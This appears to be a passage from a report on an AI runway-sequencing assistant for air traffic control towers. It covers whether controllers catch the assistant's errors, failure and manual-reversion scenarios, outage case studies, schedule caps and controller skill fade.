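Stroeve and colleagues now list a test of whether controllers notice wrong suggestions among the assessments still to do. They also suggest a computer model that would simulate the same runway traffic many times, randomly varying how controllers and pilots perform, to estimate how often an aircraft would be on the runway when it should not be. The model would need a realistic figure for how often controllers miss a wrong suggestion, so it makes sense to run the test with controllers first.

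### Experiments with imperfect advice

The closest evidence comes from simulated traffic between airports. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced controllers and an aid that detected conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with it.

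These experiments are more than twenty years old, and their simulated airspace followed a concept called Free Flight, in which pilots and controllers share decisions. They are still relevant to sequencing because they show that an aid that helps when it works can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. An airport that measured only workload and average delay would miss this effect.

People can use imperfect advice without giving up their own judgement, though. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* models how 24 participants decided whether aircraft would come too close to each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions, either without help or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The study attributes both the benefit of the advice and its limited misuse to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response.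 However, errors in one of every ten decisions constantly remind people to check the aid, and an assistant good enough for a control tower would make very few errors.

Experiments on personalised advice show how often controllers reject advice that would have worked. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) had sixteen controllers in Ireland solve conflicts by hand. About three weeks later, they received what they believed was automated advice. Half of it was recordings of their own earlier solutions, and the other half was colleagues' different but safe solutions to the same conflicts. Westin had rotated the traffic pictures so the controllers would not recognise them.

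The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the project behind the experiment, reports that they rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8% rather than 25.0%.

Westin's follow-up studies suggest why. In one, five controllers were told that advice came from either a person or a machine, and the stated source made no difference to their behaviour. Another analysis found that individual controllers kept to the same general approach, such as turning one aircraft behind the other, but varied the details, such as the exact heading. A controller may reject their own earlier solution because a slightly different one now seems better.

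In the main experiment, the controllers rejected 175 of the 512 pieces of advice, or 34%, although all 512 were workable. These rejections were not necessarily mistakes, since the controller may have had an equally good solution in mind. But they show that a rejection is poor evidence that a controller has caught an error. A tower that counted rejections in ISA's logs as caught errors could greatly overestimate how well its controllers were checking.

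The controllers also accepted more advice in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). That did no harm in this experiment, but if they did the same with wrong advice, they would accept more errors at busy times, when the gaps between aircraft using the runway are tightest.

A later European project, MAHALO, tested personalised advice together with explanations. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The advice matched the controller's own past solutions, the group's past solutions, or a calculated optimum. It appeared as a line showing the new heading, as that line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or as the line and diagram with a written explanation. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in two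 traffic scenarios.

The effects of personalisation varied. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the calculated optimum, while in one Swedish scenario they agreed least with it. One likely reason is that the optimum aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy but about 10.5 in Sweden, where it also came later than most controllers would have acted. The personal advice was also based on only six solutions from each controller for each conflict.

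The amount of explanation made no significant difference overall. How close the advice came to the controller's own preferred distance mattered more. Controllers whose preference was close to the advice generally responded just as well or better when they learned more about it, while the others tended to change it more. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the median change was zero among the controllers whose preference was close and 2.57 nautical miles among the others.

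These explanations helped controllers see whether they agreed with the advice. They might also help controllers notice wrong advice, but MAHALO did not test this, because none of its three kinds of advice was deliberately unsafe. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* suggests that good explanations should make controllers accept less advice from poor software, but presents this as a thought experiment.

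None of these results transfers directly to a runway. A controller handling aircraft between airports can choose among many workable headings, so the choice depends largely on personal preference. A tower controller deciding between BAW412 and KLM321 has two options, and one of them may become unsafe within a few seconds. Westin's controllers and those in MAHALO also sent instructions by data link, so they did not have to talk to pilots while judging the advice. A tower controller has to do both at once, which probably makes errors easier to miss.

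### Why controllers may miss more of the errors as they get rarer

Some invented figures show how often errors might get through. Suppose ISA makes 30 suggestions an hour, one in 500 is wrong, and the controller misses a fifth of the wrong ones:

$$30 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.012 \text{ missed errors an hour}$$

That is one missed error about every 83 hours. If the tower used ISA for 16 hours a day, its controllers would miss about 70 errors a year, most of which would probably cause a short delay or nothing at all.

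More accurate software would reduce this number, but perhaps by less than expected, because the controller's behaviour may change too. Suppose the controller doubts 80% of the wrong suggestions and 5% of the right ones, and catches every wrong suggestion they doubt. The table shows how often those doubts would be justified at different error rates.

| Wrong suggestions | Time between wrong suggestions | Doubts that are justified | Time between missed errors |
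|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 minutes | 64% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 500 | 17 hours | 3% | 83 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 167 hours | 0.3% | 833 hours |

When an aid is wrong one time in ten, like the one in the experiment with 2,400 decisions, most doubts are justified and checking usually finds an error. At an error rate of one in 500, a controller who checks a doubtful suggestion finds that ISA was right 97 times out of 100. Controllers might naturally start ignoring such doubts, especially when other aircraft are waiting. They also have fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. Stroeve and colleagues mention the danger that controllers may stop cross-checking ISA's solutions because the solutions are usually right.

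The last column assumes that the controller still misses only a fifth of the errors. If that share rises to 60% when errors fall to one in 5,000, the time between missed errors is 278 hours instead of 833. The software then makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the controller misses about a third as many. Even if the controller missed every error, there would be one missed error every 167 hours, half the original rate. On these figures, better software is worth having even if controllers stop checking it.

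That gain could shrink or disappear if a tower used the assistant to handle more traffic, which would leave less time to recover from each error. The same could happen if errors come in clusters, as they may. If an unusual wind makes every landing time too late, a tower could go months without a wrong suggestion and then get ten in an afternoon. The controller would probably notice the pattern after a few of them, but the first would come after a long period of correct suggestions from ISA.

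### Possible remedies

Explanations give the controller something to check, but ISA calculates them from the same data as its suggestions. If the landing time is wrong, an explanation that includes it will be wrong too. Checking also takes time. In earlier research cited by CORDIS, advice added to controllers' workload because they had to process it and compare it with their own plan. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature and calls the evidence on whether explanations affect trust inconclusive. More trust might not help, since a controller who trusts ISA more may check it less.

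A confidence display would show controllers which suggestions most need checking. Suppose ISA marks 10% of its suggestions as uncertain, and these include 70% of the wrong ones. The controller would have three suggestions an hour to check instead of 30. But a controller who caught every marked error and stopped checking the rest would miss 30% of the errors, compared with 20% in the earlier calculation. On these figures, such a controller would miss fewer errors with the display only if it marked more than 80% of the wrong suggestions.

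ISA might not reach that level in the conditions that matter most. If its developers estimated uncertainty from simulated flights, the display could show high confidence during winds that the simulations never included. They could reduce this risk by also marking any flight or weather that clearly differs from the training data. The warning would then not depend entirely on the landing-time model's own estimate.

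Researchers could directly measure whether controllers notice wrong suggestions by inserting some deliberately. Unmanned Airspace describes a three-day experiment at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, in which eight experienced controllers used a conflict-detection tool with and without AI advice. A similar experiment with ISA could include some wrong suggestions and show whether controllers handle the same traffic better unaided.

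Testing this is difficult because frequent errors put people on their guard. If eight controllers each faced five wrong suggestions and caught all 40, the true share of missed errors could still be as high as about 7%, using a 95% confidence limit and treating each case as independent. But five errors in one session is far more than a controller would normally see. If one suggestion in 500 were wrong, it would take about 17 hours of simulation to show each controller a single error. A reasonable compromise would be to include one or two unannounced errors late in a long session and test more controllers. The test would have to use a simulator, because introducing errors into live traffic would create the hazard being studied.

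Personalised advice would address the complaint that ISA is too cautious for some controllers, and it might reduce needless rejections. But if a controller habitually accepts tight gaps, the assistant would propose tight gaps too, removing a disagreement that might have made the controller check again. Stroeve and colleagues warn that personalisation could reduce ISA's value for safety. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings within an otherwise optimised system. This would limit the problem if the tower also set a minimum margin that no controller could reduce.

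Westin cautions that personalised systems can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. He also thinks personalisation may be most useful when a new aid is introduced, because it helps win acceptance. Controllers also know least about the aid's errors at that point, so before personalising the aid, a tower that followed this advice would need to test whether controllers notice its errors.

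## Managing traffic without the assistant

A controller who distrusts ISA's landing times can switch off its suggestions, and ISA can also fail. Either way, the tower changes to full manual control, in which the controller works out the order and clears every aircraft without suggestions, though other tower equipment may still work. This change, called reversion, is easy on a quiet morning, but at a peak hour the controller may start with a wrong order on the strips and more traffic than they can handle unaided.

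### What the controller still has

Losing ISA is the mildest of several failures that people might describe as "the system going down".

| What fails | What still works | Immediate problem |
|---|---|---|
| ISA's suggestions | Strips, radar, radio, view from the window | The controller has to work out the order alone |
| Electronic strips | Radar, radio, view from the window | The record of clearances is gone, and so is ISA's display |
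| Radar display | Strips, radio, view from the window | Distances have to come from pilots and approach controllers |
| Radio | Strips, radar, view from the window | The controller needs a backup radio or signal lamp to reach crews |

One fault could cause several of these losses, because ISA needs the same aircraft positions as the radar display and shows its sequence on the strips. If only ISA fails, the controller still has everything that Alicante's controllers use today. Losing ISA becomes a problem once a tower depends on it, either because the tower handles more traffic or because its controllers have had less practice working without ISA.

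### Planned, sudden, silent and late failures

For a planned switch-off, such as one for a software update, the supervisor can choose a quiet hour and the controller can check the order on the strips beforehand. A sudden failure allows no such preparation, but the controller can at least see that ISA has stopped. A silent failure is worse because if ISA's position data freezes, the strips may go on showing a sensible order for traffic that has since moved. Late output has a similar effect, since an order that is 15 seconds old places an aircraft flying at 140 knots 0.6 miles farther out than it is.

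Designers can turn some silent failures into obvious ones. ISA could show the age of its data and withdraw any order that was too old. In August 2023, the UK's flight-planning software shut itself off when it could not process a flight plan, so that controllers would not receive wrong data. That shutdown was very disruptive, but shutting down ISA would cause far less disruption in a tower where the controller already issues every clearance by hand.

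On 13 November 2026, overloaded network equipment gave controllers in the United States inconsistent data, according to the Transportation Secretary's preliminary explanation in IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reported that the problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that handle traffic between airports. The FAA halted departures for more than four hours, while controllers used the radar and radio that still worked to land about 3,500 aircraft. The company that makes SMART, the FAA's AI planning system, said its product had not caused the stop, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

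### A sudden failure at a busy time

Suppose ISA stops while 38 aircraft an hour are using the runway. KLM321 is waiting to depart, BAW412 is 4 miles out, and ISA changed their order a few seconds ago. ISA has never been in service, so no tower has an established procedure for losing it. A reasonable one would have six steps:

1. Recognise the failure and say so aloud, so that everyone in the tower knows.
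2. Stop using the displayed order. The strips still show which aircraft are there and which clearances they have, but the order may be wrong.
3. Protect the runway. Keep waiting departures off it, and decide at once what to do with any aircraft already on it.
4. Rebuild the picture by checking the strips against the radar and the view outside, starting with the nearest arrival.
5. Tell the approach controllers, who can widen the gaps between arrivals, and the supervisor, who can make the phone calls and find a second controller.
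6. Reduce the flow of traffic until the queue stops growing.

The controller protects the runway before rebuilding the picture because arrivals can't safely wait, unlike departures held beside the runway. If half of the 38 movements are departures, pausing them for three minutes also loses only about one take-off. Wider gaps from approach take longer to reach the runway, because an aircraft 10 miles out at 140 knots needs just over four minutes to land and its spacing is already largely fixed.

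A panel that studied automation in American air traffic control gave a useful way to judge such a recovery. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), it concluded that the safety consequences of a failure depend on the margin by which the available time exceeds the time people need to recover:

$$\text{margin} = T_{\text{available}} - T_{\text{recovery}}$$

BAW412 is about 103 seconds from the runway. If KLM321 has already lined up and needs 50 seconds to leave the runway clear, the controller has 53 seconds to rebuild the picture and clear KLM321 for take-off. Using invented recovery times, a controller who takes 40 seconds has 13 to spare, but one who takes 60 is 7 seconds too late, and either KLM321 has to vacate the runway quickly or BAW412 has to go around. The panel warned that using the median response time can lead to very different conclusions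 from using the longest. In this example, a tower that planned for a 40-second recovery would consider the situation safe.

Nobody has published a recovery time for ISA. Stroeve and colleagues list a sudden breakdown, a shift handover and a blocked radio frequency among the conditions that could affect its use, but neither of their two worked scenarios involves a breakdown.

A go-around during the failure would take up much of the controller's attention. If BAW412 abandons its landing just after KLM321 has taken off, both aircraft are climbing away in roughly the same direction, and the controller has to keep them apart before thinking about the sequence. ISA would normally recalculate the order. Without it, the tower and approach controllers have to agree on a new place for BAW412, then approach has to open a gap and the tower has to keep departures out of it. BAW412 also uses a second landing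 slot, so the aircraft behind it wait longer.

A shift handover should ideally wait until the traffic is stable, because a newcomer can't tell ISA's last sequence on the strips from the controller's own changes. If it can't wait, the outgoing controller should first put the strips in the order they intend to use, then go through it aloud and stay for a few minutes. It would usually be better for the second controller to join the first than to replace them, for example by handling calls to approach while the first watches the runway.

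### The capacity trap

When an assistant lets a tower handle more traffic, its failure can be harder to manage. The National Research Council panel noted that automation may raise capacity but also increases traffic density. Denser traffic leaves controllers less time to recover from a failure, and controllers who have lost practice (skill fade) need more time.

Take an invented airport that can handle 38 movements an hour with the assistant and 32 without it. The airlines have scheduled 38, and the assistant fails. If $D$ is the hourly demand, $C$ the hourly capacity and $t$ the time since the failure in hours, the number of aircraft waiting is

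$$Q = (D - C)\,t$$

and the last aircraft in the queue waits $W = Q/C$ hours.

| Time since the failure | Aircraft waiting | Delay for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 4 | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6 | 11 minutes |
| 2 hours | 12 | 22.5 minutes |

An 11-minute delay is not dangerous in itself, but its effects depend largely on where the aircraft wait. If half the traffic is arriving and the tower gives arrivals priority, all 19 arrivals land in the first hour, 13 departures take off and six wait on the ground. The queue becomes dangerous when it fills the taxiways and a landing aircraft can't leave the runway. The next arrival may then have to go around, which adds to the queue. If arrivals have to wait as well, they burn fuel and need extra instructions, which fill the radio frequency.

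The flow therefore has to fall before the queue reaches its safe limit, $Q_{\max}$. Traffic doesn't fall as soon as the supervisor asks, because some of the aircraft are already on their way. If this lag is $L$, the latest time to ask is

$$t_{\text{ask}} = \frac{Q_{\max}}{D - C} - L$$

Suppose this airport can safely hold six waiting aircraft and the supervisor's request takes 40 minutes to have an effect. The queue reaches six an hour after the failure, so the supervisor has to make the request within the first 20 minutes.

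Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the controller reaches the full manual rate immediately. If the tower manages only 20 movements an hour for the first ten minutes, while the controller rebuilds a mental picture of the traffic, three aircraft are waiting when the manual rate recovers to 32. The queue then reaches six after 40 minutes instead of an hour. Since the lag is also 40 minutes, the supervisor has to ask for less traffic as soon as the assistant fails, before anyone knows whether a restart will fix it.

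Restarting the assistant may not help much. If it comes back after an hour and demand is still 38 movements an hour, the tower can handle new traffic as fast as it arrives, but six aircraft will still be waiting. The queue shrinks only when demand falls below capacity. If demand fell to 28 movements an hour under full manual control, the queue would take an hour and a half to clear.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

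On 28 August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for British controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan used the code DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, but the software matched it to Deauville in France. It therefore calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

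Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, when a typical busy hour brought 700 to 800 plans. The centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans the software rejected.

Controllers had some time in hand because the system stored data for the next four hours of flights. But flights change their routes, heights and times, so the stored data became less accurate from the moment the software stopped. The final report by NATS, which runs air traffic control in British airspace, gives the timeline:

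| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops |
| 09:23 | Engineers tell the operations supervisor at Swanwick |
| 10:00 | Supervisors agree on traffic limits in case the fault continues |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

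NATS reported no safety incidents, and about 75% of the planned flights operated. Controllers kept traffic safe by accepting fewer flights. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the review panel put the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million.

This failure differs from losing ISA in almost every practical way. It affected most of a country's airspace for hours, and it removed information that controllers need about each flight. Staff working manually replaced less than a tenth of the software's output, whereas the invented tower above keeps 84% of its capacity without ISA. But NATS had almost two and a half hours before its first restriction took effect, while a tower controller may have less than two minutes before the next aircraft lands.

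Some of the lessons do carry over. A second copy of ISA would protect against a broken computer but not against an input that neither copy can process. The traffic limits applied only to flights that had not yet left airports in and around Europe, so they took effect with the lag shown in the formula above. Repeated restarts of the software failed because each new connection delivered the same flight plan again. A tower would be wise to keep ISA's suggestions off after a restart until the traffic is quiet and someone has checked them.

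The review also found that no single person was in charge of the incident, and engineers did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that it found a solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. In a tower, the supervisor should take charge of the response to a failure, since a controller with aircraft on final approach has no time to discuss software with an engineer.

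### The Newark outages of 2025

The approach controllers for Newark, near New York, work in Philadelphia. AIN (2025) reported that a burnt copper wire cut off both their radar and radio contact for 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. On 9 May, the main and backup lines both failed, which affected the controllers' communications and radar display for about 90 seconds. On 11 May, the FAA briefly slowed traffic after another fault while it checked the backups (FAA, 2025). On 19 May, the controllers lost their radio frequencies for about two seconds.

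These failures were much shorter than the British one but more dangerous while they lasted. An aircraft flying at 180 knots covers 4.5 miles in 90 seconds, and the controllers could neither see it nor speak to its crew. A tower controller who loses ISA can still do both. The Newark blackouts are therefore weak evidence of how well controllers can sequence aircraft unaided, because the controllers could not give instructions at all.

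The outages are better evidence of what happens after equipment is restored. On 28 April the FAA said that the equipment was working again but that the Philadelphia centre had too few staff. Some controllers had taken time off to recover from the stress of repeated outages, so the FAA slowed arrivals. Because of the staff shortage, $C$ in the queue formula stayed low long after the radar came back. A tower that calculated its manual capacity from a full roster could therefore overestimate it.

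An audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the Philadelphia centre was still nearly 50% below its staffing targets and that the FAA had limited flights around Newark as a result (Brodsky, 2026, *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*). Telecommunications-related outages had risen by 28% since the FAA moved the work from Long Island to Philadelphia in 2024, but the audit did not establish a clear link between the move and the 2025 blackouts.

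On 21 September 2026, the same centre's main circuit failed again. The FAA discovered only then that construction work had severed the backup fibre, according to AVweb's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*. Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America* reports that Newark had no commercial arrivals for about eight hours. The National Research Council panel had used a similar accident in 1998 to show the limits of reliability estimates. It doubted that any analyst would have predicted a construction worker cutting the power supply to New York's approach centre with a digger.

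A supplier's claim that its assistant works 99.9% of the time therefore calls for some caution. If the tower used the assistant for 16 hours a day, it would be unavailable for about six hours a year on average. Those six hours could be 36 failures of ten minutes each or one failure lasting a whole afternoon, and only the afternoon-long failure would cause a serious queue in the example above.

### Failures closer to a sequencing assistant

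The best comparison would be an arrival manager that failed while radar, radio and flight data kept working. Public reports of such failures are hard to find, perhaps because controllers can often absorb the loss with some extra spacing, which causes a delay but no incident to investigate. It could equally be that nobody records these failures separately, so the lack of reports is poor evidence that they are harmless.

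A fault at Denver in September 2025 is a closer parallel than the British or Newark cases. Problems with the automation between two air traffic control units forced controllers to hand flights over manually, and the FAA slowed traffic into the airport. Delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 1,800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom outage*. In the invented example, the assistant would have to be out for 2 hours and 40 minutes before the last aircraft waited 30 minutes.

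At Denver, losing a routine aid for handing over flights caused long delays even though traffic kept moving. Those delays can't be used to estimate how much capacity a tower would lose without ISA, because choosing a runway order is a different task. No figure from the 2025 trial of ISA has been published either, so an airport would have to measure its traffic rates with and without ISA in a simulator before scheduling any extra flights.

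### Whether to cap schedules at manual capacity

The safest rule would be to schedule no more flights than controllers can handle unaided, which is 32 an hour in the example. A failure of the assistant would cause no lasting queue as long as the controllers recovered quickly. The assistant could still reduce workload and warn of conflicts, but it would no longer allow the airport to schedule more flights, which is one of the main reasons to buy it. With four peak hours a day, the airport would give up 8,760 movements a year. Without the cap, ten one-hour failures a year would each leave six aircraft waiting, so a strict cap is hard to justify by delays alone.

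The British review rejected a comparable demand for full manual backup. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff, available around the clock in the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It also argued that so much typing would introduce more errors, and the panel accepted both points. The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because one failure on the scale of 2023 cost as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years, and the software had been in use for only five years when it failed. The argument about errors is stronger, because a backup that gives controllers wrong data would defeat its purpose.

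Newark shows that a regulator can cap a schedule, but that doing so is hard once airlines have sold the flights. The FAA held three days of meetings with airlines in May 2025. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025) then confirmed a reduction from 77 movements an hour to 56 during runway construction and 68 for the rest of the summer. United Airlines said that its cuts had come at significant cost. In September the FAA (2025) raised the limit to 72 and extended it to 24 October 2026. The FAA based the limits on construction, staffing and equipment, not on how much traffic controllers could handle without an assistant. Still, the case suggests that an airport should set its limit before it uses an assistant to add flights.

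A better limit would depend on how quickly the airport can reduce its traffic. In the example, the tower handles about 3 aircraft in the first ten minutes after a failure and 16 in the next thirty. Adding the 6 that can safely wait gives a limit of about 25 aircraft in 40 minutes, or 38 an hour. The schedule of 38 is therefore just acceptable, with no margin. One go-around in that time lowers the limit to 36. If the controllers on duty manage only 30 movements an hour instead of 32, the limit falls to 35.

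Reducing traffic sooner would help more than slightly faster manual work. If approach controllers and neighbouring centres could cut the flow within 20 minutes, the same tower could accept 41 aircraft an hour even with a go-around. That is more than it can handle with the assistant working, so this kind of failure would not require a cap. An airport that can't cut traffic that quickly should schedule fewer flights and base the limit on its slower controllers and a short-staffed shift. The manual rate also has to come from controllers who have recently worked without the assistant, because a rate measured before the assistant was introduced may no longer be accurate a few years later.

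## How controllers could lose the skill of sequencing

A tower's manual rate can fall even if its equipment stays the same, because controllers who follow ISA's sequence get less practice at working out their own. Nobody knows whether this would happen at Alicante. Stroeve and colleagues report no test of unaided skill in the 2025 trial, and one session per controller would have been too short to show skill fade. For now, the best guides are which parts of the job ISA takes over and what has happened to other controllers, pilots and doctors.

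### Which parts of the skill controllers would still practise

To sequence aircraft, a tower controller predicts when each one will reach the runway, judges whether a gap is long enough, plans a few moves ahead, revises the plan when something changes, and carries it out through spoken clearances. EUROCONTROL's *Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (2004) also breaks the work into parts to predict how automation will change it, separating the level of automation from the mental side of the job.

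The table applies this to the earlier example, in which BAW412 approaches too fast and ISA moves KLM321 back.

| Part of the skill | Without ISA | When the controller follows ISA | Practice left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Estimates when BAW412 will land | Relies on ISA's estimate | Little |
| Judging gaps | Decides whether KLM321 can leave in time | May check ISA's answer | Some |
| Planning ahead | Orders the next several aircraft | Plans beyond the aircraft ISA has ordered | Some |
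| Revising under pressure | Finds a new order | Receives a new order | Little, unless ISA is late or wrong |
| Speaking clearances | Clears each aircraft by radio | Does the same | All |

ISA only partly affects planning ahead because its early requirements limited its suggestions to the next three aircraft. At 40 movements an hour, three aircraft use the runway in about four and a half minutes. Controllers would still plan beyond those three aircraft, but many of their hardest decisions probably fall within that time.

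Prediction is the part of the skill most at risk. To get better at it, a controller has to commit to an estimate and then see whether it was right. If ISA's order appears first, the controller may never make an estimate, and a smooth landing then confirms ISA's order without testing the controller's judgement. In the earlier invented example, ISA made 30 suggestions an hour and the controller doubted about 5% of them. A controller who worked out the order only when in doubt would do so once or twice an hour instead of 30 times.

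The abilities also support one another. Controllers who handle traffic between airports are less aware of the traffic and choose less efficient solutions when they leave detecting conflicts to software, even if they still solve the conflicts by hand. A controller who stops predicting landing times may therefore also get worse at judging gaps, even if they still judge them every few minutes.

### Why the loss matters when the assistant fails

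*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when necessary. She starts from the point mentioned earlier, that people are left with the tasks machines can't handle, including the takeover. Taking over requires skill, but physical skills deteriorate without practice, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they rarely need it. Automation removes the routine work that provided the practice. Yet when operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

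Bainbridge adds that someone out of practice finds it harder to interpret what happens next. Suppose ISA is off and BAW412 reaches the runway ten seconds earlier than the controller expected. A practised controller would suspect the wind, but one who has relied on ISA for a year couldn't tell whether the cause was the wind or an error in their own estimate.

Her premise about lost practice fits ISA less well than it fits a power station, because the operators she describes mostly watched, while a controller at Alicante would clear an aircraft every 90 seconds at busy times. But she also discusses computers that only give advice. She writes that people who follow advice react more slowly than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

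Bainbridge's premise that the takeover comes at a difficult time applies better to ISA's errors than to its breakdowns. A computer can crash on a quiet morning, but wrong landing times are more likely in winds that ISA's training data did not include, and those winds also make landing times harder to predict without ISA.

She also distinguishes skill from operators' mental picture of the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A controller who has followed ISA all morning may be as skilled as ever but have only a vague idea of the traffic. A few minutes of manual work fixes that problem but does not reverse skill fade.

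In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI. Earlier automation often replaced manual work, but AI is aimed at perception and thinking, so people now stop practising those skills. Endsley had previously described an "automation conundrum": the more automation people have and the more reliable it is, the less likely they are to notice critical information and be able to take over. She also considered AI not very intelligent. That judgement is now outdated, but her argument about skill doesn't depend on it, because a better assistant gives controllers fewer reasons to work out the sequence themselves.

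Much of the research behind the conundrum concerns what people notice while automation is running, so it is better evidence that controllers could lose track of the traffic than that they could lose skills over several years. But Endsley gives a reason to think controllers might not notice their skills fading. In an analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situational awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures. If controllers judge their skills equally badly, a tower can't rely on them to report when they need practice.

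### Experienced controllers and newcomers

A controller who sequenced traffic for ten years before ISA was introduced may gradually lose the skill, and a trainee who starts afterwards may never acquire it. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* treats these as separate questions, and also considers whether the people affected are aware of the change.

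The loss of skill could go unnoticed for years while controllers who trained without the assistant are still working. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Controllers in the hazard review of ISA, a sequencing assistant, felt they could compensate for its failures. But they had all learned to sequence traffic without it, so their confidence is weak evidence that future recruits could do the same. Stroeve and colleagues think new controllers would be unlikely to develop the experience they need to decide when to ignore ISA, and would be more likely to rely on it blindly.

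If a tower with 20 controllers replaced one a year, after ten years half of its staff would have learned the job with ISA. Some of them would by then be instructors or supervisors. Bainbridge points out that calling a supervisor is no solution if the supervisor is out of practice too. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly says that an organisation's capacity may erode as AI makes individual expertise less valuable. A tower could keep the same number of licensed controllers and still lose the people who could teach unaided sequencing.

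### What is known about controllers

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a long, unplanned break in practice. EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021) warned controllers and other aviation staff that accuracy, speed and effectiveness decline without practice. Of 56 controllers at three airports in one European country, 78% agreed at least to some degree that their skills might have declined since the pandemic began. Controllers at the large airport perceived more skill loss than those at the smaller ones.

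These are opinions, and the pandemic removed far more practice than ISA would, because with so few aircraft flying, controllers did less of every task, including speaking clearances. IFATCA raises the same concern about AI, particularly for manual conflict resolution and decisions under pressure, but provides no data.

Direct measurements are rarer. Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tested five military approach controllers and trainees in a simulator, and again two to four months later. Each test used a busy scenario based on the group's most complex exam. At the end, the instrument landing system failed, and the controller had to guide an aircraft down by radar, which is rarely necessary in real life. The researchers tracked the controllers' eye movements and aircraft positions, and an instructor assessed their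 work.

The two tests showed no significant differences, but this is weak evidence that the skill lasts. The study reported only descriptive statistics because the group was so small. Two of the five participants also kept working operational shifts between the tests, so they had stayed in practice.

The first test may be more informative. Two instructors had not handled complex traffic for 18 months. One met the standard without further training. The other, the only expert in the group, fell below it and used five training sessions before the break. This goes against the researchers' model, in which experts generally keep their skills longer. But one of the licensed controllers, who had handled complex traffic recently, also needed some extra training, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation.

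None of these controllers had used an AI assistant during their break. Their results suggest how long a break might have to be to matter, but not what happens to a controller who handles heavy traffic every day while software proposes the order of aircraft.

### What pilots and doctors can show

An experiment on flight planning comes closer to ISA's effect because it concerned mental work. All participants planned a flight manually in the first and last of five sessions, held two weeks apart. In the three sessions between, one group planned manually, another used automation, and a third alternated between the two. The automation group therefore went eight weeks without manual planning. Its performance declined most and its workload was highest. The manual group's performance declined least, and the alternating group's decline was in between.

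The experiment had no comparison group that went without planning, so it can't show whether automation did any harm beyond taking away practice. That matters little for a tower, where less practice would be enough to cause the problem. The difference in timing matters more, because participants did the task once a fortnight, whereas a tower controller would keep handling live traffic on every shift and would probably lose skill more slowly.

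Some evidence about manual flying comes from accidents. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, as a case of skill degradation. After faulty airspeed readings, the automatic system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled. But the article quotes a passage from the accident report that attributes the crash to "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". People can't lose a skill they never learned, so the accident is better evidence for the concern about newcomers.

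*Flight rules for clinical AI* reports that a senior pilot called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated route on their displays. They depended on automation and lacked the skill and confidence to fly manually. Accidents show that suddenly having to fly manually can be dangerous, but not how common the loss of skill is or how quickly it develops. Flying also requires fine control by hand, which sequencing doesn't.

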